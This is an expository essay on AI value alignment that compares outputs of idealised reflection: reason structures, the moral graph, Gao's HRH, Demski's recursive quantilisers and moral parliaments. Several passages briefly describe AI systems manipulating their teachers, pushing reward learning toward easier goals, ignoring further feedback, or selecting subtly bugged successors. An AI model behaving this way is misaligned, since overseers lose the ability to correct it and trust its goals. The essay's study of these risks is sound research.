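A context *K* is a situation in which somebody must choose from the available options. A property is a feature that an option has in a context. Some properties belong to the option everywhere, as a vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu. Others depend on the context, such as being the most calorific dish on the menu. A reason structure has two parts:

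- A relevance function *N*, which gives the set of properties *N*(*K*) that matter in each context *K*.
- A weighing relation ⊵, which compares sets of properties. *S* ⊵ *T* means that the properties in *S* together weigh at least as much as those in *T*.

*N*(*x*, *K*) denotes the relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*. Option *x* is permissible in *K* exactly when *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

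The woman's principle was that she shouldn't leave people who depend on her unless they agree. Two properties, "good work" and "abandons someone", could represent it. Moving abroad always has the first, and it also has the second if her parents depend on her and haven't agreed. Staying has neither. Suppose any set of properties without "abandons someone" outweighs any set with it, and that otherwise "good work" outweighs having neither property. If her parents depend on her and object, moving has both properties, so she must stay. If they agree, moving has only "good work", so she should go.

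The weighing relation may leave some sets of properties incomparable, and it doesn't have to give each property a fixed weight. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that an action's being illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it if someone wants to protest against that law. Dietrich and List call a theory holistic if a property can count differently depending on which others accompany it.

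A reason structure can also represent choices that no ranking of the options can. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the largest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, he may take the medium or the small one, so a ranking must place these two level. But if the big piece is gone, the medium one is the largest and he must take the small one, so the ranking must place the small one higher. A reason structure can represent both cases with only one relevant property, "not the largest piece on offer". One could keep the ranking by including the whole situation in each piece's description, but Dietrich and List object that the ranking would then only restate the guest's permitted choices.

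Properties can also depend on who is choosing. Suppose two fathers, Alf and Bert, agree that a parent should give his own child's welfare twice the weight of another child's. One plan gives Alf's son 6 units of welfare and Bert's son 2, and another gives them 3 and 6. Alf scores the plans at 14 and 12 and should choose the first. Bert scores them at 10 and 15 and should choose the second. The fathers share one account of what matters, but no single ranking of the plans fits them both. People reflecting together might reach this kind of agreement, whereas if they followed Harsanyi's theorem they would look for one utility function for the group.

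### The same choices for different reasons

Two reason structures can permit exactly the same choices until a new option appears. Dietrich and List discuss three ways of helping people, in an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Suppose a health minister can afford only one of them:

- Cure one young person of a terminal illness, for a total welfare of 5,000.
- Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, for a total of 10,000.
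- Save several billion people from a very slight impairment, for a total of 15,000.

One minister cares only about total welfare. Her successor also cares about it, but considers a choice disrespectful if it leaves somebody with a far greater loss than anyone would have suffered under an available alternative. The successor prefers any choice that isn't disrespectful to any that is, and otherwise goes by total welfare. Dietrich and List assume that treating the slight impairment is disrespectful whenever the terminal illness could be cured instead, and that no other choice is disrespectful.

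| Available programmes | Minister who counts welfare | Minister who also counts disrespect |
|---|---|---|
| Considerable, slight | Slight | Slight |
| Terminal, considerable | Considerable | Considerable |
| Terminal, slight | Slight | Terminal |
| All three | Slight | Considerable |

While the terminal illness has no cure, both ministers fund treatment for the slight impairment, so their choices don't reveal their disagreement. When a cure is discovered, the first minister keeps funding the same treatment, but the second switches to treating the considerable impairment, even though the new option is the cure. If an early round of reflection had passed on only its verdict between the two original programmes, that verdict would not have been enough to determine what to do once the cure arrived.

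The second minister's choices between pairs go in a circle, like the traveller's preferences among cities. She chooses the considerable programme over the terminal one, the slight over the considerable, and the terminal over the slight. A dealer who offered her one exchange at a time could drain her budget if she treated only the two programmes in each exchange as available. But if she knows that all three are available, treating the slight impairment is disrespectful at every stage, so she exchanges the terminal programme for the considerable one and stops. Her weighing of the properties is transitive, so she can escape the dealer by keeping track of her options, without changing her values.

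Some moral theories might agree about every possible choice and still differ in their reasons. Derek Parfit thought that the best versions of three rival moral theories were climbing the same mountain from different sides. The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks the difference between theories that agree on every choice matters little. Dietrich and List disagree because they think a moral theory should also explain what makes an action right.

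Dreier seems to be right about a machine that only has to act. But the difference matters for deliberators with more rounds of deliberation ahead, because they can examine a reason and reject it. If they concluded that the second minister's idea of disrespect was confused, they would know which of her verdicts to reconsider.

However, a reason structure doesn't explain what makes a property a reason. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a structure in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice. We can rule out that structure by stipulating that the relevant properties are the person's reasons, but then we assume we already know what her reasons are.

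Dietrich and List acknowledge a similar point. If any property may count as relevant, including "being this option in this context", then every possible set of verdicts fits some reason structure. A reason structure is therefore informative only if somebody first decides which properties could be reasons. Korsgaard's test is one way for the person to decide this herself. She can ask whether she endorses choosing a drink by the colour of its cup, and she presumably doesn't.

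### Separating values from impulses

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, argues against looking to preferences for what people value, because people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values. It proposes instead that an AI system follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role negotiate the standards.

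If reflection returned something similar, the result would contain norms for many different roles. A judge may have to ignore reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, while a historian writing about the same crime should use it. The two could still agree about how good every outcome is. In a reason structure, the role would be part of the context and help determine which properties matter.

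*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) turns this criticism into a research programme for AI systems and institutions. Its main objection to preferences is that they mix values with impulses, addictions, fads and social pressure. If the woman takes the job, her choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to her colleagues.

Idealised reflection is supposed to remove such influences, so this charge applies less clearly to preferences that survive it. Economists and philosophers have also proposed ways to exclude choices made under addiction or to correct preferences for bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that all these methods rely on judgments from outside the theory of preference, such as what counts as full information or as a distorting condition.

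That is also true of idealised reflection, since whoever sets it up must have some view about which influences would corrupt it. But this shows only that the process needs such judgments. The output might not have to contain them, just as a jury's verdict can be one or two words long even though the court needs elaborate rules of evidence.

Their argument about disagreement is stronger. Suppose one person wants to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants to restrict harmful speech because it threatens people's safety and dignity. If they exchange reasons, each may learn something from the other and they may find a policy that serves both concerns, whereas if they exchange only rankings, they learn only that they disagree. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about moral progress. In a record of preferences alone, the change from accepting slavery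 to rejecting it looks like any other change in taste. A reflection process that runs for many rounds needs a way to tell improvement from drift.

They set three requirements for a model of value:

- It should resist distortion. It should separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and separate a considered change of values from one that results from manipulation.
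- It should represent shared values and norms. When an audience applauds, for example, the applause is a way of expressing appreciation. A private taste for clapping would be a poor explanation.
- It should generalise. It should include enough of the justification for a value that people can apply the value in new situations and trace the result back to something they had endorsed.

Edelman and colleagues call models that meet these requirements thick models of value. Philosophers call an evaluative word such as "good" thin because it expresses little more than approval, and a word such as "generous" thick because it also describes what someone is like.

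Ordinary prose doesn't qualify as a thick model, even if it is full of thick words. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or try to do some of both by explaining the ideas. The instruction doesn't determine which is right. Edelman and colleagues treat law differently because it includes precedents and procedures for interpreting its own texts. Deliberators who wanted to return a page of wise advice would also have to say how to apply it.

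The approach with the most detailed trial treats a value as a policy of attention, meaning a set of things a person looks for when she chooses. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts towards a value, because intimacy is part of what she values in the friendship, while being open is just a practical condition for eating there.

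Describing values by what people attend to gives some protection against mistaking a shared slogan for a shared value. Two people may both say they value honesty, but if one looks for places where her evidence is weak and the other notices whether her words feel true to who she is, they have different values.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the approach on 500 Americans recruited to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three difficult requests to an AI assistant. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to stop neglecting his homework for the computer. The third was a request to describe the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

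A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the assistant should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the participant had acted on the value, or about someone they admired for it. It then used the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit their cards. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants reached a card they could use, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

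The next step was to find out how the values fit together. In a given context, a person considers value *A* wiser than value *B* if, once she has learned to choose by *A*, she no longer needs to choose by *B*. This could happen because *A* clarifies what was important about *B*, or because it balances *B* with other things that matter. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, and use that to decide when to put honesty first.

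To collect these judgments, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the less wise value to the wiser one for that context, and the network of these links is the moral graph.

To choose the best value for a context, they ran PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, on the graph. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values link to it. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the recommendations from person to person. A popular vote for the job would probably favour somebody well known.

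The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and participants took a median of 15 minutes. The links formed only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they combined the results. They also left out conflicts that nobody could resolve, about 4% of cases. Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. Each participant also saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair.

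In 60 conversations, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As the researchers counted more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. This is evidence from only one value in one controversy, but if the pattern is general, a large group can find the people with relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand.

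The researchers also mixed cards written for the other two questions in with the cards for each participant's own question. Participants judged both kinds wise to apply about equally often, 38.2% of the time for their own question and 38.3% for the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. But they had selected the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, which might explain some of the result.

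The largest weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how easily a convincing story can sway people. A useful test would be to write equally persuasive stories about the reverse changes and see whether participants approved of those too.

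The study also took place in only one country. Its fairness ratings measure how people felt about the result, and people could feel that a mistaken graph was fair too. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. They add that the best value for a person may not be the best for an AI system in the same situation. For example, a human therapist and an AI therapist may need different values.

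A graph like this could replace the utility function in HRH, although fifteen minutes with a chatbot falls far short of idealised reflection. Each round would start with the previous graph and return one with new values and links. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar. They hope a superintelligent AI system could add links for people to check, because people can often recognise a good step in moral reasoning that they would not have thought of themselves. They contrast this with coherent extrapolated volition, which they think treats people as black boxes whose wishes a system must infer. Their evidence that people can check these links is that participants accepted other people's values as wiser than their own, but this evidence comes from the same persuasive stories.

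The commenter who criticised HRH for assuming a utility function could make the same complaint here. Someone might conclude after long reflection that lying is always wrong, whatever good the rule protects. A values card has no place for an absolute rule, so the interview would turn her conclusion into a list of things to attend to. Edelman and colleagues compare their constraints to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without determining what anyone says. But if people who reflected well wanted to return a rule, this grammar would hinder them just as requiring numbers would.

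### Reasons inside a utility function

A defender of the utility function can handle most of these examples by describing the outcomes in more detail. The woman could give 8 to living near parents who need her and 3 to living near parents who don't. The function then ranks her options correctly when her brother takes over their care. The second minister could give a lower number to treating the slight impairment when she could have cured the terminal illness instead.

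Decision analysts already do something like this in multi-attribute utility theory, where they describe each option as a combination of properties and assign utilities to the combinations. Schwarz regards Dietrich and List's model as a rebranded version of this theory that also lets different properties matter in different situations. Utilities can encode the ordinary reasons in these examples quite easily, but whether they can encode every possible verdict is a larger question.

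He also distinguishes two kinds of reason, only one of which belongs in an account of values. When someone carries an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a good reason to carry it, but she values being dry, not the rain. The rain is evidence that an umbrella will help. A utility function that scores being dry, together with her beliefs about the weather, fully explains her choice.

A utility function still omits why a property has the weight it does. Suppose the woman and her brother agree on the utility of every outcome, including a large penalty for breaking a promise. She arrived at the penalty through an argument about how strangers come to trust each other, while he has simply always felt that way. If somebody refutes the argument, she should reconsider the penalty, but he has no new reason to. Their utility functions can't represent this difference because they are identical.

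Dietrich and List's reason structures have the same limitation. They specify which properties matter and how much, but not what supports those judgments. The moral graph does slightly better because each link includes a story about why one value replaced another. Edelman and colleagues want a model that can represent someone valuing honesty because it enables trust, or valuing family as part of a flourishing life.

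In HRH's revised process, the deliberators could pass these arguments on. But someone outside the process who received only the final function could not repair it if one of the arguments behind it turned out to be wrong.

### Choosing when reasons conflict

A richer output is harder to act on. The student who couldn't rank law against music may have reasons for each career that don't outweigh the other's. In one appendix, Dietrich and List consider three rules for turning such reasons into a choice. Suppose she can choose law, music, or the slightly worse-paid law job:

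| Rule for what she may choose | Result |
|---|---|
| An option whose reasons match or outweigh those for every other option | Nothing |
| An option whose reasons no other option's reasons strictly outweigh | Law or music |
| An option whose reasons match or outweigh those for as many options as possible | Law |

Their standard rule, in the first row, leaves her with no permissible choice. The rule in the last row picks law for a bad reason, which is that law outweighs the worse-paid law job while music outweighs nothing. Without the worse-paid job she could have chosen either career, so under this rule her career depends on an offer she would never accept. The middle rule is the most sensible for her, but it doesn't help her choose between law and music, and she would still need something like Thornley's policy to avoid ending up in the worse-paid job through a series of trades.

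The moral graph has similar trouble with cycles. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles when a dispute is really about who wins and who loses, and no wiser value can satisfy both sides. For these cases, they suggest building separate models for different people or using another method, such as a vote.

They also define an alignment target, the thing they want to build from people's values, as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function for training. For example, raters could score an AI system's possible answers by how well each one follows the top-ranked value for the context. Using the graph therefore requires numbers again, but they would be temporary, and people could recalculate them whenever the graph changed.

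In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues described thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. This matters less for people with centuries to develop the theory than for an engineer who needs a system soon. But a utility function comes with a clear rule for choosing under uncertainty, and the deliberators would have to choose such a rule for a reason structure. They might later find good reasons to change it.

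## The case for a procedure that stays open to revision

If deliberators can change their rule for choosing, they can also change their account of which reasons matter and the methods they used to reach it. One response is to treat the method, the new process *R*′, as the real output of a round of HRH. The utility function *U*′ is then only a provisional result, which people may act on but should never treat as final. Courts work roughly like this. They decide today's cases, but a later court can overrule those decisions, and a legislature can change how courts work.

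### Gao's optimality argument

Gao's claim that HRH is the best achievable reflection process, up to constant factors, gives a reason to put the process first. His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that people could devise a better reflection process than HRH.
2. The person deliberating inside HRH could devise it too, because she has the same abilities and at least as much time.
3. She would then make it the process for the next round.
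4. From that round on, HRH is the better process, so all it has lost is the time she took to find it.

In computer science, "constant factors" are overheads that don't grow with the size of the problem. If the woman needs a month with her notebook to think of the five-person discussion, HRH stays a month behind, even if it runs for centuries. Gao makes the same argument about who should deliberate, how to set up the starting conditions and how to protect the process from noise. People would find any improvement using their present way of thinking, so they could also find it inside HRH.

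He doesn't claim the result would be good. There may be better values that people could never think of, even with all the help they could build for themselves.

The argument also counts against half of his own definition, because deliberators who devised a better kind of output than a utility function could not pass it on. The argument works only if people can replace every part of the process, including the form of the verdict. Dropping *U* from the definition would allow this. Each round would return only *R*′, and anyone who wanted a verdict would put the question to *R*′.

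Even then, the deliberator has to recognise a better process when she thinks of one. During her month alone, the woman might think of both the five-person discussion and a year's study with one very persuasive teacher. She has to choose between them by her present standards. If she tends to mistake confidence for wisdom, she will choose the teacher, and studying with him may not correct that tendency.

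The deliberators must also be able to undo early errors in later rounds. They can easily redo a bad calculation. But Gao also lets them act on the world, and if they build a powerful AI system with the wrong goals in round three, they may be unable to correct the mistake in round forty, even with a wiser method.

Finally, the deliberators must remain able to correct a bad revision. Suppose the five decide that the member who argues the other side is wasting their time, and they abolish the role. They will then hear fewer objections to everything, including the decision to abolish it. If each round has a 1% chance of adopting a process that nobody can correct, the chance of avoiding this is about 37% over a hundred rounds and below 1% over five hundred. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every round, because the deliberators get better at spotting bad revisions, the total risk stays below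 2%. Gao's argument needs the risk to shrink roughly like this, and he gives no reason to expect that beyond the deliberators' ability to think of safeguards.

### Delegating to the past

A commenter objected that people reflecting on their values need not always hand the decision to someone later. He pointed to an appendix of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The appendix considers a chain of delegates, each of whom can leave a decision to a future version of herself. Sometimes a delegate will realise that she is in a poor position to go on, perhaps because the AI system has no way to get her food for the night, and will wish the system had made a different decision some time ago.

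Christiano and colleagues want her judgment to guide the system's earlier choice, because the system should act now in ways that keep people safe later. The commenter describes this as letting people delegate to the past, so that the whole chain is self-consistent.

HRH doesn't provide for such a judgment. A deliberator in round forty can improve round forty-one, but she can't change what happened in round three. This matters little if the reflection takes place in a sealed simulation with unlimited supplies, but much more if the deliberators are living in the world while they think.

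If people judge a decision after living through its results, the futures they rate highest may be ones in which somebody has manipulated them into approving. Christiano and colleagues warn that using these judgments raises problems of subtle manipulation. People could instead judge predicted futures in advance, which removes the incentive to influence the judges, but they would then lack any wisdom they would have gained along the way.

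There may also be more than one consistent chain. Whether the woman moves abroad or stays, her decision may turn her into someone who approves of it, so asking both later selves doesn't settle what she should do.

Gao could reply that the deliberators would adopt a process with backward delegation as soon as they thought of it. But this would protect only the decisions they made afterwards, so his claim still depends on their having done no permanent damage before then.

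### Learning without a gold standard

HRH leaves open how a process should learn from people who may be wrong about anything, including how the process should learn. *Learning Normativity* (2020), by Demski, who also argued against utility functions on complete worlds, is about this problem. By normativity he means correct behaviour, or roughly whatever people mean by "should". His model is the way people learn a language. A child learns English from adults who make mistakes, and she learns to recognise them as mistakes. Nobody can state all the rules of grammar, the rules people can state have exceptions, and even a fluent speaker sometimes misjudges a sentence. Nearly everyone learns to speak correctly even though there is no gold standard, meaning a source one could treat as the truth.

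Demski wants a machine to face the same conditions when it learns what it should do, so it must be able to doubt any piece of feedback. One method is to record only how strongly a remark supports a conclusion. Suppose a remark favours "this plan is bad" by four to one. A learner that started with even odds becomes 80% confident that the plan is bad. If earlier evidence had made the plan four times as likely to be good as bad, the learner becomes only 50% confident. In either case, later evidence can outweigh the remark.

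This handles weak feedback but not misunderstood feedback. Someone who calls a plan "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and she may judge carelessly just before lunch. Demski wants the learner to be able to revise its view of what she meant, even by remarks she made long ago.

Engineers usually train a learning system with a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. Demski doesn't expect anyone to write one they would be happy for a system to optimise. The usual response is to have the system learn human values instead. But then somebody has to specify how it should learn them, and a mistake in that specification may reward it for manipulating its teachers. The system could learn how to learn, but the same problem then arises one level higher. Each step seems to help somewhat, so Demski would like the system to learn at every level. People can give feedback on only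 a few levels, so what the system learns at one has to carry over to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost all of them.

Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how the system thinks, since they can often recognise bad reasoning even when they can't fault the answer. Ordinary Bayesian updating makes poor use of such criticism. Suppose four hypotheses each have a probability of 1/4, and two of them share a faulty line of reasoning. If a person rules out one of these two, the other three rise to 1/3 each, including the one that shares the fault. Demski wants the system to lower its confidence in that one instead.

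He wants every part of the system that can change its behaviour to be open to correction. If a separate component took criticism and adjusted everything else, nobody could criticise that component. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, one of the sequels, presents this openness as a way to recover from the designers' mistakes. People who write a loss function mean that "good things are roughly in this direction", but the system gets an exact definition of good things. If the system can learn a whole new way of doing things, no mistake in its architecture has to be permanent. Requiring reflection to return a utility function could be one such mistake.

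But Demski says it is quite unclear how such a system should update its beliefs. Each hypothesis includes a view of how to judge hypotheses, including itself. An observation that raises confidence in one hypothesis also gives more weight to its view of how to judge the others, which changes confidence in them, and so on. It seems to Demski that this kind of updating has to violate Bayes' law.

In the discussion of his 2020 post, Demski gave an argument very close to the one Gao published two years later. He hoped for a theory that nobody could expect to beat, because anyone who could say why another mechanism was better could tell the system, which would take the explanation into account. Gao's deliberators have to think of the improvement themselves, whereas Demski's system has to understand and accept it when told, which is why he spends so much effort on how the system should listen.

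Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 for a small group trying to imitate peer review, thought the language example was misleading. Journalism and fiction, for instance, have different norms about facts, so a system with superhuman language skills would be better than people at many separate tasks but no closer to one ideal English. This fits the idea that norms depend on roles. He also noted that a learner that judges itself would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and that nothing guarantees that all such learners would reach the same norms. He still found the agenda useful as a description of open problems.

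### Quantilisers that choose their successors

To show that his demands were not impossible, Demski sketched a system intended to meet them. Its basic part is a quantiliser, which optimises only mildly to allow for errors in its scores. A quantiliser needs a value function *V* that ranks options, a "safe distribution" *S* that rarely produces disasters, and a fraction *q*. It picks at random from the top *q* of *S*, as ranked by *V*.

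The friend's idea of choosing at random from the hundred most promising of a thousand lives is a form of quantilisation. Suppose people like the woman have actually led these thousand lives, and one of them is a disaster that his estimates fail to detect. A random choice among all thousand then has a chance *c* = 0.1% of disaster. If he chooses at random from the top fraction *q* instead, the chance is at most *c*/*q*, because in the worst case the disaster is among the lives he rates highest.

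| Lives he chooses from | *q* | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Best 100 | 10% | 1% |
| Best 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Single best | 0.1% | 100% |

If he knows *c* and how much risk he will accept, he now has a reason to consider a hundred lives rather than ten. But he still needs a good value function and a source that really does produce few disastrous lives.

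Demski's idea is to find these by quantilising too. In the version he gave in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, from December 2020, the options are question-answering systems. One can ask such a system a practical question, but one can also ask it for a value function to judge other systems, or for a safe distribution of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. People supply a rough safe distribution of systems and a rough value function based on their feedback.
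2. A quantiliser selects from these, which gives a new distribution of systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems from the new distribution, takes a value function from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilises again.
4. It repeats the third step until another round makes no difference.

People can then put their practical questions to a system from the final distribution. Each value function only selects what comes next, so the procedure never has to rely completely on any one of them. A lesson about how to judge systems applies in every round, because every round selects the same kind of object. The systems can also inspect one another's code, so people can teach them to reject suspicious reasoning. The first round takes human feedback literally, while later rounds may interpret it more intelligently. Demski hopes this would always give people control over the result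 without binding the procedure to their exact words.

His first version lacked this feature. It turned each comment into a permanent update, so a better understanding of what people meant did not change how it treated their comments. It also let harmful systems in the initial distribution select successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs. The harmful systems would then be gone from the final distribution, so criticising them there would have no effect. A bad revision could become entrenched in HRH in the same way, since everyone responsible for it might have left by round forty.

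The revised version fixed these problems in principle, but Demski found others. A single quantiliser with *c* = 0.1% and *q* = 10% has at most a 1% risk of disaster. The recursive procedure quantilises repeatedly, and after a hundred rounds these limits add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The total could stay small if each round made the systems much better at detecting disasters, but Demski couldn't show that they would improve fast enough.

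The procedure can also drift. One badly chosen value function selects worse systems, these supply worse value functions, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects this. Demski expects that many different value systems are equally self-consistent, so a check for consistency might not reveal that the procedure had drifted to the wrong one. He also sees no guarantee against someone exploiting the changes between rounds with a series of bets, as the dealer exploited the traveller.

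The ideal version also assumes that people give all their feedback at the start. In practice they would add some as they saw results, and a half-trained system might already assign near certainty to their being wrong about something important and ignore further feedback. Demski began to suspect that quantilisers were the wrong starting point. He later suggested that each round should consider only systems close to the current one, and should continue only if the new one is better and has, say, half the risk. But closeness is hard to measure, because a system that differs in a single answer may lead to a successor with opposite values.

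One critic in the discussion doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels and thought Demski was asking for more than anyone needs. The critic would rather build a system that is good enough for now, falls back on safe behaviour outside a list of approved situations, and lets people repair it and lengthen the list over time. Demski answered that people would eventually want to automate those repairs too. If people can't keep six levels in mind, he would have the system act on the feedback they would give with more working memory, to the extent that they regard people with better memories as better reasoners.

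The critic's plan also stays open to revision, but people outside the procedure make the revisions. This seems the better choice for a machine that somebody has to build soon, but it doesn't help with idealised reflection, where there is nobody wiser outside the procedure to revise it.

Demski continued the project in a sequence called *Pointing at Normativity*. After 2021 its titles shift from quantilisers to meaning, agency and feedback. The latest, from about 2025, is *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence*.

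### A parliament in place of a ranking

A moral parliament is a much simpler procedure for someone who can't decide between moral theories. Bostrom suggested it in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the first formal account. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. People who had reflected for a long time without agreeing on a theory could return the seats and rules of such a parliament, and those who thought further could change how many seats each theory has.

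Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group can then affect the result, so a majority has a reason to bargain with it. But a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone had rejected, so they let the delegates believe there will be a lottery, while the option with the most votes actually wins.

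Suppose the woman gives 60 seats to the view that she mainly owes care to her family and 40 to the view that she should make the most of her talents. Each view scores her options on its own scale:

| Option | Family view (60 seats) | Talents view (40 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 |
| Go for two years | 6 | 6 |
| Go for good | 1 | 10 |

Without a deal, 60 delegates would vote for her to stay and 40 for her to go for good. Under the lottery they expect, those votes are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 to the family delegates and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 to the talents delegates. The talents delegates then offer to vote for her to go for two years if 40 of the family delegates will do the same. There would then be 80 votes for going for two years and 20 for staying, which is worth 6.8 to the family delegates and 5 to the talents delegates. Both groups gain, so they agree, and she goes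 for two years.

If the two scales were comparable, weighting the scores by 0.6 and 0.4 would give 6.4 for staying and 6 for two years, so she would stay. Newberry and Ord see the parliament's tendency to compromise as an advantage. They also like that nobody has to compare one theory's scores with another's. Each group of delegates looks only at its own column, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous gets no extra seats.

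But the deal looks good to the family delegates only because they have been deceived about the voting rule. Under the real rule, their 60 votes would have secured them a 10, but they end up with a 6. Since the delegates are imaginary, this wrongs nobody. Still, the woman knows how the vote really works, and if she identifies strongly with the family view, she may wonder why she should accept the result.

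The result also depends on what else the parliament is voting on. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who forbid only pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

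This seems doubtful if dinner is the only motion. The first two groups, 70 delegates in all, prefer linguine to curry, and only the 10 who count all animals prefer curry. Those 10 have little to offer the others. If the parliament is also voting on other matters, they can trade their votes on those for votes on dinner, which most of the 70 don't care much about. So the best meal for Kira may depend on whether her parliament is also discussing her career.

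The order of votes can matter as well. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they vote without bargaining, and the winner of one vote faces the remaining option, the order decides everything:

| First vote | Winner | Final winner |
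|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C |
| B against C | B | A |
| C against A | C | B |

Newberry and Ord call this kind of circularity a major theoretical defect. A person who puts each decision to her parliament separately may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have made. She could avoid this by holding one vote on all the decisions of her life, but nobody could work out the result. They suggest convening the parliament for the sort of decision where common sense recommends it. This is reasonable advice, but it means that the procedure itself doesn't determine what the parliament votes on.

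She can avoid a vote on some decisions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations so that each charity's share is proportional to one's confidence in the theories that recommend it. Money is easy to divide this way. The woman can't live in two countries at once, but she could come fairly close by spending two years abroad.

A harder problem arises when a parliament can revise its own rules, because the majority may design a successor that leaves the minority out. People who tried to design such systems for AI never solved this. The 60 family delegates could vote for a new parliament with no seats for talents, and no later vote would bring them back. Permanent seats would prevent this, but they would also keep a theory in parliament after later thinking had refuted it. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should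 be able to repeal its earlier decisions, and any process of reflection that used a parliament would need to settle that.

### What the procedure recommends today

An agent has to act now, and these procedures all give it instructions even though their verdicts are never final. A parliament votes, people can ask a recursive quantiliser a practical question, and Gao would estimate what HRH will eventually conclude. The agent can act on a verdict that may later change, just as a judge can send someone to prison under a law that a later court will strike down.

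Some actions are permanent even when the verdict behind them can be revised, so the procedure should take account of how hard each action is to reverse. If the job offer expires on Friday and the procedure recommends asking again later, the woman has in effect turned the job down. Suppose she thinks further reflection is equally likely to favour staying or going, and that the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Committing now to either has an expected value of 5. A trial period that lets her choose correctly afterwards is worth 10 minus whatever she loses by the delay, so it is the best option if she loses less than 5.

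Acting before the learning is finished carries another danger. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may deliberately push the learning in one direction, or refuse to learn at all. Suppose the woman's friend has to bring about whatever she eventually endorses, and it is much easier for him to arrange for her to stay. He could introduce her only to people who stayed at home and are happy. He would then succeed by changing her verdict instead of following it. A procedure needs some rule against this, and the rule has to survive every later revision.

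So even a very open procedure has to keep something fixed, but it would be a mistake to fix the rule that no verdict can be final. If the deliberators became convinced, after every check they could devise, that one utility function was right and that further thought could not improve it, this rule would stop them from returning it. It seems better to let them close a question, and to require more evidence the harder the question would be to reopen.

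## Can every output be rewritten as a utility function?

The form of reflection's output may not matter. A defender of the utility function can offer to translate whatever reflection returns, even a code of rules or a procedure with no final verdict, into a utility function that the same acts would maximise. If such a translation always exists and loses nothing, HRH's requirement of a utility function does no harm.

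### The all-purpose construction

One translation works for almost anything. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation she could reach, and a history is a complete record of what happens, including her own acts. For any policy, define a utility function on histories:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if she follows the policy throughout history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent who follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, and an agent who might depart from it expects less. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever actions it requires.

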